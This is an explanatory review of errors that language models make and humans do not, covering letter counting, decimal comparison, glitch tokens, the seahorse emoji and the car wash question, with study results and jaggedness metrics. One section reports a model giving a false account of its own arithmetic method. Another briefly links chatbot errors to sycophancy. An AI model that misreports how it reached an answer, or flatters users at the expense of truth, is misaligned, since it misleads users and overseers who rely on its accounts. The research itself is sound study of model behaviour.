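# Failures of language models that humans do not show, and what they say about the gap to human-level cognition

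## What counts as a failure that humans do not show

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text one small piece at a time. The best of them now solve math problems that had been open for decades, but they still get some questions wrong that almost any adult answers correctly. These errors matter to users, who need to know when they can rely on an answer, and to anyone asking how close the models are to human-level cognition, since a person with comparable mathematical ability would rarely make them.

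Two publications from late 2026 show how widely models' abilities vary. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, produced by an internal OpenAI model, that smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. In November, *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported that models from several companies fail on questions about simple pictures. In one picture, the task is to count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them, and in another it is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

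The contrast is between systems of the same generation, as there is no evidence that the model that produced the proof also miscounts mugs. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the proof's version in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs, does not match the written paper. However, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution.

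### How a language model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are often pieces of words several letters long. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, built a miniature language out of the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The language has 17 tokens, one for each of the 15 tiles, one for the empty square and a full stop. A sentence starts with 16 tokens that record the scrambled board. Each later token names the next tile to move, and the full stop marks the solved puzzle. A model trained only to guess the next token is in effect choosing moves when it continues such a sentence correctly.

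Full-size models learn in the same way from web pages, books and transcripts. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes one training step. The model receives an unfinished sentence, "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. "Deserved" should receive a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters, the strengths of its internal connections, to make the word that actually followed more probable. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had about 175 billion parameters.

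A model trained only to predict text only continues text, so developers train it further. Paid workers choose the best of several replies to a prompt, and training shifts the model towards the replies they prefer. Developers also train the model on tasks with checkable answers. A model that works through thousands of mathematics problems can learn which methods lead to the right answer, according to a New York Times story that The Indian Express published in April 2026. Developers rely heavily on this kind of training to build reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

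A trained model still outputs probabilities, and the software that runs it usually draws the next token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats. The model can therefore answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so a single screenshot of an error is little evidence of how often the error occurs. The usual measure is single-run accuracy (pass@1), the share of items a model answers correctly when asked once. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested reached 96 to 98% on this measure, but averaged only 85.8% on a stricter score that requires consistent success across repeated runs and closely related versions of a question. Failures on easy tasks are thus uncommon in the best models, and a test that asks each question once will miss many of them.

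### The definition and what it leaves out

A non-human failure is an error on a task that nearly all competent adults get right under comparable conditions, or a kind of error that people do not make. The definition applies to answers, whatever caused them, and excludes much of what people complain about in language models.

Lack of knowledge is the clearest example of a failure that does not count, because humans show it too. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models that anyone can download on quiz questions in several European languages. The models did well on science and encyclopaedic topics, but on contemporary and popular culture, accuracy among the larger ones ranged from 0.41 to 0.72. Many adults would also do badly on such questions. In a pilot comparison in the same study, however, people's scores fell gradually as the questions grew harder, whereas on topics where the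 models were weak, they scored about equally low at every level of difficulty. If that pattern holds up in a larger study, the models' gaps in knowledge would be spread across difficulty levels differently from people's.

People share many of the models' errors. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), separates errors that people typically avoid from errors in which models reproduce human biases. Like people, models show anchoring, in which an early piece of information pulls later judgements towards it, and they respond differently to logically equivalent descriptions of the same choice. People also remember events that never happened, so they too can make confident false statements about the past. Some shared errors differ in degree. Old information disrupts people's recall of newer updates, but Song and colleagues cite evidence that it disrupts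 models' recall far more. Such an error meets the definition only where nearly all people still succeed and the model fails.

Some tasks are hard for both language models and people. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, wrong answers from two strong models and the best human participant usually fitted one or two clues but not the rest. Familiar solutions were easier for models and people alike. But when the participant could not think of a good answer, they left the line empty, whereas models that ran out of tokens had mostly been looping through the same candidates.

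Before any of these distinctions apply, someone has to check that the model's answer is actually wrong. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question sets, all twelve models missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the official answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous in 65 of the 107. This count is provisional because a language model made the judgments, but questions that every model misses are still a natural place to look for errors in the answer key.

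### Three cases

For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilograms of steel and 1 kilogram of feathers weigh the same. The Japanese article *生成AIはなぜ単純な質問を間違えるのか* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports the example from a textbook by François Chollet and Matthew Watson, who attribute the mistake to the many web pages that carry the trick question with one kilogram of each. Nearly every adult who reads the altered question with care gets it right, so this is a non-human failure. A hurried reader might make the same mistake, so humans and models have to be compared under similar conditions. Researchers call two versions of a question a minimal pair if, like these, they differ in one fact that changes the right answer.

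In *Jagged Intelligence*, a social media post of July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave another case, in which ChatGPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier" instead of three. The model receives the word as tokens and has no direct view of the letters, which helps to explain the error. It still counts as a failure that humans do not show, because a literate adult who only hears the word can spell it and count the r's without seeing any letters either.

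Invented citations are harder to classify. Models sometimes cite works that do not exist, and The Yale Review essay mentions the related case of confident summaries of nonexistent books. Patients with certain kinds of memory damage make a similar error, filling gaps with detailed false accounts that they sincerely believe. Neurologists call this confabulation, and healthy people show milder forms of it. Models may differ from humans in how readily they make the error, since a healthy adult asked from memory for a source on an unfamiliar subject would usually admit to having none. The case remains borderline until researchers ask people and models for references under the same conditions and compare how often each invents them.

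### Reading a wrong answer

All of these judgements infer ability from answers, so they need to distinguish competence from performance. Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion, which other factors can raise or lower. An accountant who adds up a column wrongly at midnight still knows how to add. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) gives a rough numerical version of this distinction. It tested 13 models on differently worded versions of each question and compared "latent capability", what a model can get right, with "reliable capability", what it gets right every time. The paper calls the difference the reliability gap. Latent capability overstates competence, since repeated attempts at a question with few plausible answers will sometimes succeed by luck.

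Brittleness is a large change in performance after a change to a problem that leaves its structure and difficulty the same. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports results for 21 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had answered correctly in the original wording, and this figure ranged from 8 to 82% across models. The median model also answered at least one rewording correctly for 64% of the questions it had originally got wrong, so the original wording does not consistently raise or lower scores. These percentages measure instability, but random sampling can also change answers, and some rewordings may confuse people too. The percentages would be evidence of a non-human failure only if compared with human scores on the same rewordings.

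Contamination, the presence of test items or close variants of them in a model's training data, mostly inflates the model's successes. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review gives the example of GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. If a model's high score on a hard task comes partly from memory, the gap between that success and its failure on an easy task is smaller than it looks.

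The human baseline is the measured score of people on the same items, together with the conditions they worked under. The score depends on who the people are. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) name two main options, a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts. For the definition above, ordinary adults are the right choice, and their score has to be close to perfect. Kelly and colleagues describe a weaker requirement for their test, that a majority of humans can complete the tasks.

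### Jagged intelligence

Karpathy's post with the miscounted r's also introduced "jagged intelligence", now the common name for the mixture of strong and weak results. O'Toole (2026) traced the wording in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Within minutes of the post, the management scholar Ethan Mollick replied that he and his co-authors had used the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 paper on professionals using AI at work. Karpathy answered that he might have come across the phrase there.

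According to Mitchell, a person's ability at one skill often predicts their ability at similar skills, but this is not true of models. Somebody who can multiply fractions, for example, can almost certainly count mugs. This contrast is easier to defend than Karpathy's, which was that people's abilities, unlike those of models, are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Karpathy overstates how uniform human abilities are, since a fine novelist may be hopeless at algebra.

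Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, build the comparison with people into their measure. For each task *i* they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human mean *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

The method caps extreme *z* values, for example at 3 and −3. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of these values across all tasks. In a worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human mean on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, which gives *J* = 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the mean, and *J* fell to 0.91. These numbers do little more than illustrate the method, because they cover only two tasks and the reference group for the mathematics was experts.

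The formula shows that a model can have non-human failures without being jagged, and the reverse. For example, a model that fell equally far below people on every task would have an index of zero but a great many non-human failures. One that matched people on easy tasks and far surpassed them in mathematics would be jagged but might have no such failures.

### A classification of failures

Song and colleagues sort reasoning failures by scope and stability. They define a failure as an answer that departs significantly from expected logic, relevance or factual correctness. This definition does not include a comparison with human performance, so only some of the errors in each of their types count as non-human failures.

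| Type | What it covers | Likely non-human | Not non-human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental failure | Weaknesses that stem from a model's architecture or training and appear across many tasks | Miscounting a handful of letters | Anchoring |
| Domain limit | Poor results in one field where people expect competence | Failing false-belief tasks that children pass | Errors in advanced physics |
| Robustness failure | Adequate results that change under minor variations | Failing a problem after a character's name changes | Reacting to how a choice is framed |

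The type of an error is not enough to establish whether humans make it too. Song and colleagues class errors in multiplying long numbers as fundamental, yet few adults can multiply long numbers in their heads. The same survey cites a finding that models can get the first digit of a product right but fail to give the last. The last digit is easy for a person because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors. We would therefore not expect this particular error from people, even though they find the whole task hard.

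Another of the fundamental failures is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot supply "B is A". This is a strong candidate for a failure that humans do not show, at least for simple identities that adults reverse without effort. The survey relies on studies of models up to OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which newer systems have surpassed, so it is a better guide to the kinds of failure than to how often they occur now.

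### Kinds of evidence

Research on these failures tends to start with a user posting a surprising error, such as a chatbot's advice to walk to a nearby car wash, which others then try to reproduce. These reports show that an error can happen but seldom record how often, and many concern weak systems. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy points out that people who judge AI by the free version of ChatGPT have seen outdated models. Controlled experiments can identify what triggers an error by changing one feature of a question and repeating the runs. Larger tests made of easy tasks give failure rates for many models, though the rates depend on how the designers chose the items.

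Researchers using any of these designs can simply assume that people would succeed. Studies that give people and models the same tasks measure how well people do, which is sometimes worse than the designers assumed. Observing models at work over hours or days shows which failures also occur outside tests, but researchers have less control over the conditions. Theory and small training experiments address why the failures arise, usually in systems far simpler than the models that first showed them.

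## Errors reported by users and what was found inside the models

Between 2023 and 2025, users and researchers found odd errors in language models that specialists could later explain, at least in part, by how the models work. Some of the five cases below arise from the form in which text enters or leaves the model, some from the text it learned from, and some from how it works out an answer. The first four cases are wrong outputs. In the last, a model adds two numbers correctly but then gives a false account of how it did so.

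### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

When users asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", most models of 2024 answered two. The difficulty starts with the tokenizer, a program that splits text into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with a number. The model then looks up an embedding, a list of learned values, for each number. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4 receives the word as "str", "aw" and "berry". The first piece has one r and the last has two, but the three numbers don't contain that information.

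The model therefore has to learn the spelling of each token from whichever passages in its training text reveal it. It has to do this many times for the same word, because a capital letter, a space or a punctuation mark can change how the tokenizer splits it. Rabe and colleagues list 16 ways of writing "strawberry", which together use 22 different tokens. "Apple" has 11 entries in GPT-4's vocabulary.

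A model that says "strawberry" has two r's may still have learned the spelling. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that ChatGPT counted correctly when the user asked it to list the letters first and then count the r's in the list. The primer also states that models "cannot reason over the word" because they receive only a number, but that claim is too strong, since the workaround succeeds. The models could not reliably spell and count without writing out the letters first. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, code-named Strawberry, answered correctly without the extra prompt, though it took about 22 seconds.

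Researchers disagree about how much tokenization contributes to letter-counting errors. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors concern letters that occur more than once in a word. It suggests that a model may not register that "berry" has two r's, may identify the letters in each token but fail to add them up, or may favor zero and one because those are the usual counts. The paper concludes that counting is the main problem and that tokenization does not play a fundamental role, because the frequency of a word or token did not affect the results. But the first of the three possible reasons concerns tokens, so the question remains open.

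Rabe and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They trained pairs of small models on the same text in the same order. One model in each pair used ordinary embeddings, while the other used the average of an ordinary embedding and an embedding that encoded the token's letters and their positions. The models in the largest pair, each with just over 900 million parameters, then answered 5,000 questions about spelling.

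| Task | Ordinary embeddings | Spelling added |
|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Spell the word backwards | 0% | 0% |

Adding the spelling more than doubled counting accuracy, so tokens are part of the cause. But the model that had the spelling still got nearly three-quarters of the counts wrong, which supports the view that counting is a separate difficulty. Both models are tiny by commercial standards, and the balance between the two causes could differ in a larger one.

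The wording of a question can also contribute to a miscount. Transluce, a research organisation, makes a tool that shows which neurons, the individual units of a network, are active while a model answers. In a comment under its announcement, *Introducing Transluce*, a user described asking a Llama model how many "rs" are in "berry". The model answered zero. The tool showed active neurons associated with currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, the model gave the correct answer, two. This is one prompt to one model, but it suggests that a model can miscount because it misinterprets the question.

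Two studies tested letter counting on many words instead of one. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) had GPT-4o count the r's in 7,790 English words and reported a significant failure rate. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), inspired by Karpathy's strawberry example, used 500 random words and also asked for the total number of letters and the number of distinct letters. Both open and proprietary models struggled. Rabe and colleagues report that by January 2026 many models answered the original question correctly, but recent ones still failed on small variants. They give examples but no failure rate, so letter counting was still a problem in early 2026, though it is unclear how often models failed.

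### Judging 9.11 larger than 9.9

In 2024, users also found that chatbots judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. As decimals, 9.9 is larger, because it equals 9.90. But in much ordinary text, 9.11 comes after 9.9. September 11 follows September 9, verse 11 of a chapter follows verse 9, and version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.9. Many tokenizers also keep "11" as a single token, which makes it easy for a model to compare 11 with 9 and get the wrong answer. A short question gives the model little context for telling whether the numbers are decimals, dates, verses or versions.

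In 2024, Transluce examined the error in a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using the pair 9.8 and 9.11. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk on the organisation's tools, Steinhardt explains that a language model first writes a short description of what activates each neuron. He rates these descriptions as equal to or slightly better than those written by humans. An interface called Monitor then lists the neurons most active on a given prompt. For the two numbers, these included neurons associated with dates, such as that of the September 11 attacks, and with Bible verses. When the researchers switched such neurons off, the model gave the right answer.

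The answer changed when the researchers intervened on these neurons, which is evidence that the neurons helped to cause the error. Their activity alone would not have shown this, because a neuron can be active without affecting the answer. However, a neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and its description may cover only one of them. A larger model could also make the same error for another reason. With these reservations, the most likely cause is the training data, from which the model learned several ways of ordering the same strings.

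This failure may not be unique to language models. Children learning decimals often think 9.11 is larger than 9.9 because 11 is larger than 9. The users who posted the error did not check how many adults avoid it.

The 9.11 comparison has circulated for so long that a correct answer from a 2026 model would mean little. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on more general questions. Its 44 combinations of task and number format include comparing magnitudes and counting digits, with numbers of both familiar and unfamiliar lengths. It tests Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning and again with a lot of reasoning, which can show whether working through the steps removes an error. Researchers were running such tests in August 2026, which suggests that they did not consider number comparison a solved problem, but does not show that current models still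 get 9.11 wrong.

### Glitch tokens

A glitch token is a token that makes a model behave strangely. Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, usually with a program that finds frequent strings in a large collection of text and gives each one its own token. They then train the model on a different or more heavily filtered collection, where a string that was common in the first may hardly occur. If so, training barely changes the token's embedding, which stays close to its random starting values. When a user types the string, the model receives an input that it never learned to connect with anything.

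The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported in 2023 that OpenAI's models of the time could not repeat the name. One model answered "distribute" instead, and similar strings drew evasions or insults. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) introduced a procedure for finding such strings. It uses a model's weights to pick out tokens that were probably undertrained, then prompts the model to repeat them. The procedure found undertrained tokens in a wide range of models.

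Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes a similar exploration of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. The models were told to repeat a given string and output nothing else. They mistook the token " Nameeee", which begins with a space, for an emoji or a mathematical expression. The models came out around the turn of 2025, roughly two years after the first reports, so publicity had not ended the problem. None of this evidence covers models released in 2026. We expect glitch tokens to persist wherever developers build the vocabulary and the training set from different text, although developers can avoid them by deleting the neglected tokens or training on them.

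Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of an error that humans do not make, because a literate adult can copy an unfamiliar string letter by letter. It also has the least bearing on how close models are to human cognition, because it comes entirely from the input format and the training data, through a mismatch between two collections of text, and affects strings that hardly anyone types.

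### The seahorse emoji

There has never been a seahorse emoji. In September 2025, people began posting ChatGPT's replies when asked for one. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* shows GPT-5 going back and forth on whether the emoji exists while printing horses, unicorns and sea creatures. The model eventually reaches the right answer and suggests a combination of existing emojis.

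The explanation lies in the last stage of the computation. By the time a model is ready to produce a token, it has built up an internal vector *h*, a long list of numbers that represents what should come next. The output layer stores a vector *u* for each token *t* in the vocabulary and scores the token by how well the two match:

score(*t*) = *h* · *u*ₜ

To print "hello", the model has to build a vector *h* that resembles the stored vector for "hello". According to the account quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, the model likewise builds a vector for a seahorse emoji that is roughly "seahorse" plus "emoji". This method works for a fish or horse emoji, but no token matches a seahorse emoji, so a token with a similar vector gets the highest score. Spicker gives a similar account on a personal blog and adds that the model cannot distinguish an exact match from the best available substitute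 at this stage.

The model can detect the mistake only after the wrong emoji is in the text. It is then likely to output a correction and a new attempt, which fails for the same reason, so the cycle repeats. This explanation is plausible and fits the symbols that appear, but it comes from blog posts that have not been peer reviewed.

This leaves open why the model assumes that a seahorse emoji exists. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two suggestions from Theia Vogel, an independent researcher who analysed the case early on. Models may have picked up the belief from people who hold it, or inferred it from the many other sea animals that do have emojis. Many people on Reddit and TikTok are certain they remember a seahorse emoji, and a formal proposal to add one failed in 2018. Models therefore share this false belief with humans, and probably got it from their training data. Humans do not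 share the model's loop of repeated attempts, because a person who looks for the emoji on a phone's keyboard will fail to find it and stop.

Futurism linked the replies to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to please the user at the expense of the truth. The output layer explains the wrong symbols without sycophancy. Training that rewards helpful-looking answers could still make a model less likely to say that no such emoji exists, and the published screenshots cannot rule this out.

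In heise's test, Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly, while Claude did little better than ChatGPT. These results are all from 2025. Language models still generate text using the stage of computation that produces the error, so a better test of a 2026 model would be to ask for another plausible but nonexistent emoji that nobody has written about.

### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, produces answers without writing out any steps. It identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and followed how they influence one another. When the model adds 36 and 59, two routes run in parallel. One uses the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate a sum in the low nineties. The other uses only the final digits and relies on what is in effect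 a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two results are combined to give 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had arrived at 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. This explanation was wrong, as the features they had traced showed no sign of that procedure. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations by people in its training data, while separately developing its own way of adding because it helped predict the right digits.

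People, like the model, can give a plausible explanation for their behavior that does not match its cause. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them.

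The parallel is limited because Nisbett and Wilson studied influences on judgement that people are generally unaware of, whereas carrying is a deliberate procedure that an adult who has just used it can normally report. A person who reported carrying the 1 without having done so would be unusual, but we would need to ask people about their mental arithmetic under similar conditions to know how unusual. The language model study also covers only one model answering without written steps, so it does not show how models released in 2026 add, or whether a reasoning model's written steps accurately record what produced its answer.

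### What a case report can establish

A single case report that others can reproduce is enough to refute the claim that a model never makes a certain kind of mistake. It also gives specialists a specific error to investigate. The screenshots of 9.11, for example, gave researchers a reason to examine how a model compares two decimals, which led to the finding about Bible verses.

A user's report of an error provides very little evidence of how often the error occurs, because answers vary from run to run and users post the surprising failures, not the thousands of correct answers. Asking the same question repeatedly is a cheap way to estimate the frequency. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), an anonymous website, grew out of a post of 6 September 2025 about the missing seahorse emoji. One early release of the benchmark made 360 calls to AI models for a total of 61 cents.

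Many reports also leave out which model the user was talking to and whether it was set to reason before answering. These details matter because some models answered the strawberry and seahorse questions correctly while others from the same period did not. ChatGPT's seahorse replies are not enough to support Futurism's claim that the most advanced models remain "extremely prone to making huge factual errors". They concern one question about one emoji, and two competing chatbots answered it correctly. The claim may still have been true in 2025.

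Case reports do not include a human baseline. Users who post errors assume that people would do better, which is safe for counting the r's in "strawberry", doubtful for the seahorse emoji and untested for the 9.11 comparison. Sometimes the question itself is flawed. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) reworded their puzzles whenever a model found a logically valid answer they had not intended. Questions in posted screenshots are seldom checked this way.

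Once an error is publicized, a developer can add the question to the training data, and even if nobody does so on purpose, articles about the error will end up in later training sets and search results. This seems to have happened with the seahorse emoji. Gemini answered correctly and described the online discussions and the fact that other AI models invent the emoji. A corrected answer can also reflect a real improvement, as with o1-preview, which got the strawberry question right by working through it. Testers can tell the two apart by asking variants that have not been in the news. The letter-counting variants that Rabe and colleagues tried suggest that at least part of the progress was limited to the word "strawberry". Well-known errors can therefore disappear quickly while the underlying weakness remains.

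Several research groups have built tests from errors that users reported. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues started from posts by the statistician Colin Fraser, who had been making small changes to familiar problems that models then got wrong. They wrote altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and found that models that solved the originals almost perfectly did much worse on the altered ones. Kelly and colleagues also started from such reports when they created their test, Humanity's First Exam. Researchers studied the car wash question, a single viral prompt, by varying it under controlled conditions.

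## The car wash question, from anecdote to controlled experiment

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin posted that he had told four chatbots, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, according to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The Indian Express reported that when Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, asked several chatbots about taking his car to a repair shop 50 meters away, they also told him to walk.

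The answer depends on the car having to be at the car wash, which the question never states. An unstated requirement of this kind is a hidden constraint. Like other case reports, the first replies could not show how often chatbots miss hidden constraints, whether people miss them too, or what a model that answers correctly has understood.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Within days, Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through a single service, put the question to 53 models. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) reports that each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. On a single run, 42 chose "walk". Wunderlich then ran each model ten more times. Five chose "drive" every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models), 15 chose it on some runs, and 33 never did.

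The repeats showed that some of the first correct answers were flukes. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, answered "drive" on the first run and "walk" on the other ten. Its reasoning, which hardly changed between runs, was that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and a walk might therefore pollute more than a 50-meter drive. Even on the run that Wunderlich had to score as correct, the reasoning did not involve the need to have the car at the car wash.

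Opper has a commercial interest in the result, and the write-up promotes Opper's tools for giving models more context. The counts are easy to check, because Wunderlich published the data from every run. His claim that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that always failed is less secure. One of them was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Jo got that model to answer correctly in 17 of 20 runs by changing its instructions.

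Because many people had objected that humans would fail the question too, Wunderlich asked Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements online, to put the same choice to 10,000 people. Only 71.5% chose to drive. With so many participants, chance is unlikely to have moved this figure by more than one percentage point. Wunderlich describes the participants as people with "two buttons and no time to think". A bigger worry than chance is that he does not say how Rapidata recruited them, what they gained by taking part or whether anything screened out careless answers.

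Careless clicking could explain some of the errors. But random clicks would be right half the time, so 57% of the participants would have had to click at random to produce all the wrong answers. That is a lot even for a task with nothing at stake, so some people probably did focus on the short distance, as the models had.

This baseline weakens the case for calling the error a non-human failure. Rapidata's figure does not show whether nearly all adults would get the question right if they read it carefully. Wunderlich goes too far when he concludes that GPT-5, which answered correctly seven times out of ten, was about as reliable as the average human. GPT-5 changed its answer from run to run, whereas the 71.5% describes differences between people who each answered once. A person who knows that the car has to come along would presumably give the same answer ten times.

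### Whether the question is unclear

Another objection is that the question is badly worded. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a social media user who called the example "stupid and unclear". Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at the company, partly agrees, because a model has to guess what a user intends and can hardly be blamed for guessing wrong when the question is deliberately murky. The question does not say where the car is, and somebody might want to walk over first to see how long the queue is.

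Ambiguity might excuse the answer "walk", but it does not explain why the models gave it, because they seldom mention anything like this when they explain their answers. Jo sorted the wrong answers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three groups. In about 70%, the model treated the question as one about distance, and in about 20% it added that walking saves fuel or is better for the environment. In the remaining 10%, it acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but recommended walking anyway.

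Jo also tested the objection more directly by supplying the missing facts. In one condition, Jo told the model in its instructions that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving under this and five other sets of instructions, with the distance changed to 100 meters.

| Instructions | Recommended driving, out of 20 runs |
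|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert advisor | 0 |
| Advisor, with facts about the user and her car | 6 |
| Advisor, with the STAR format | 17 |
| Advisor, with STAR and the facts | 19 |
| All of these, with retrieved background information | 20 |

STAR is a format for answering job interview questions in which the speaker describes the situation, the task, the action and the result. It gave the model no new information about the car, yet it helped far more than the facts did. Jo attributes this to the task step. In all 17 correct answers, the model had written a task about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it had written about the person. Once the model had mentioned the car, it tended to take it into account in the rest of the answer. The last three rows of the table differ by only one to three runs, so they are weak evidence of what the further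 layers add.

When the model failed with no instructions, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model then corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases, although the question nearly reveals the answer. This suggests that the model knew enough about car washes but failed to use that knowledge.

The STAR instructions worked much less well inside a longer prompt. In a second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 runs with the short STAR instructions. Jo then placed the same format inside the instructions of an interview-coaching app, which run to more than 60 lines. The model recommended driving, the correct answer, in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo suspects the cause is lines such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to state a conclusion before it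 has reasoned. One reply began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps and ended by telling the user to drive.

This explanation is plausible, but Jo did not remove the suspect lines to see whether the score recovered. Jo also did not run Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so some of its perfect score may be due to the newer model rather than the format. The model ran without extended thinking, which fits a remark by Chris Hay, another IBM scientist, that the models that fail are typically small or have thinking switched off.

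### How a model can be right without noticing the constraint

The right answer to every question in these tests was "drive", so a model that always recommended driving would have passed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their study, *The Model Says Walk*, around this problem. Detecting such a model requires a question where the car doesn't need to be at the car wash, such as whether to walk or drive there to buy a gift card. A model that keeps track of where the car needs to be should say "walk", while one that has learned to treat driving as the safe answer will still say "drive".

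Their first experiment used seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This let them read off the probability the model gave to each answer, without having it write any text. They computed a score,

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

which is positive when the model favors walking. They then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the hidden constraint governed the decision, the score for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance.

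Six of the seven models behaved quite differently. Their scores for the car wash fell with distance along nearly the same curve as their scores for coffee, only lower:

*s*(car wash) ≈ *s*(coffee) + *δ*

Here *δ* is the effect of the constraint, a roughly constant negative number. At 10 meters, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash. The constraint lowered the score, but +4.9 still means odds of about 130 to 1 in favor of walking. The model still favored walking to the car wash at one kilometer and switched to driving at two. For coffee, it switched at five kilometers.

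The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues argue that it was no better at recognising the constraint, since its curve had the same shape as the other models' and its *δ* was an unremarkable −2.5. It differed in having a weaker general preference for walking. It scored only +0.9 for coffee 10 meters away, so a small shift was enough to make it prefer driving.

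The shape of the curve is weaker evidence for GPT-OSS-120B than for the other six. Someone who understood the constraint perfectly could still feel surer about driving as the distance grew, but would never recommend walking at short range, and GPT-OSS-120B never did so in the sweep. But other results support the doubts about it. It chose to drive in only one of Opper's ten runs, where it had to write out its reasoning, and it came last in the broader test that Li and colleagues ran next.

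### Five kinds of hidden constraint

That test, the Heuristic Override Benchmark or HOB, has 500 prompts. Each scenario combines a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with one of five kinds of constraint. Li and colleagues ran 14 models ten times on every prompt and had another language model grade the answers. On the 142 basic scenarios in which a constraint applied, accuracy averaged 84.2% but varied greatly with the kind of constraint.

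| Constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The store is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A gas station does not repair tires | 83.9% |
| Capability | A person cannot carry a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car cannot drive on a flat tire | 93.3% |

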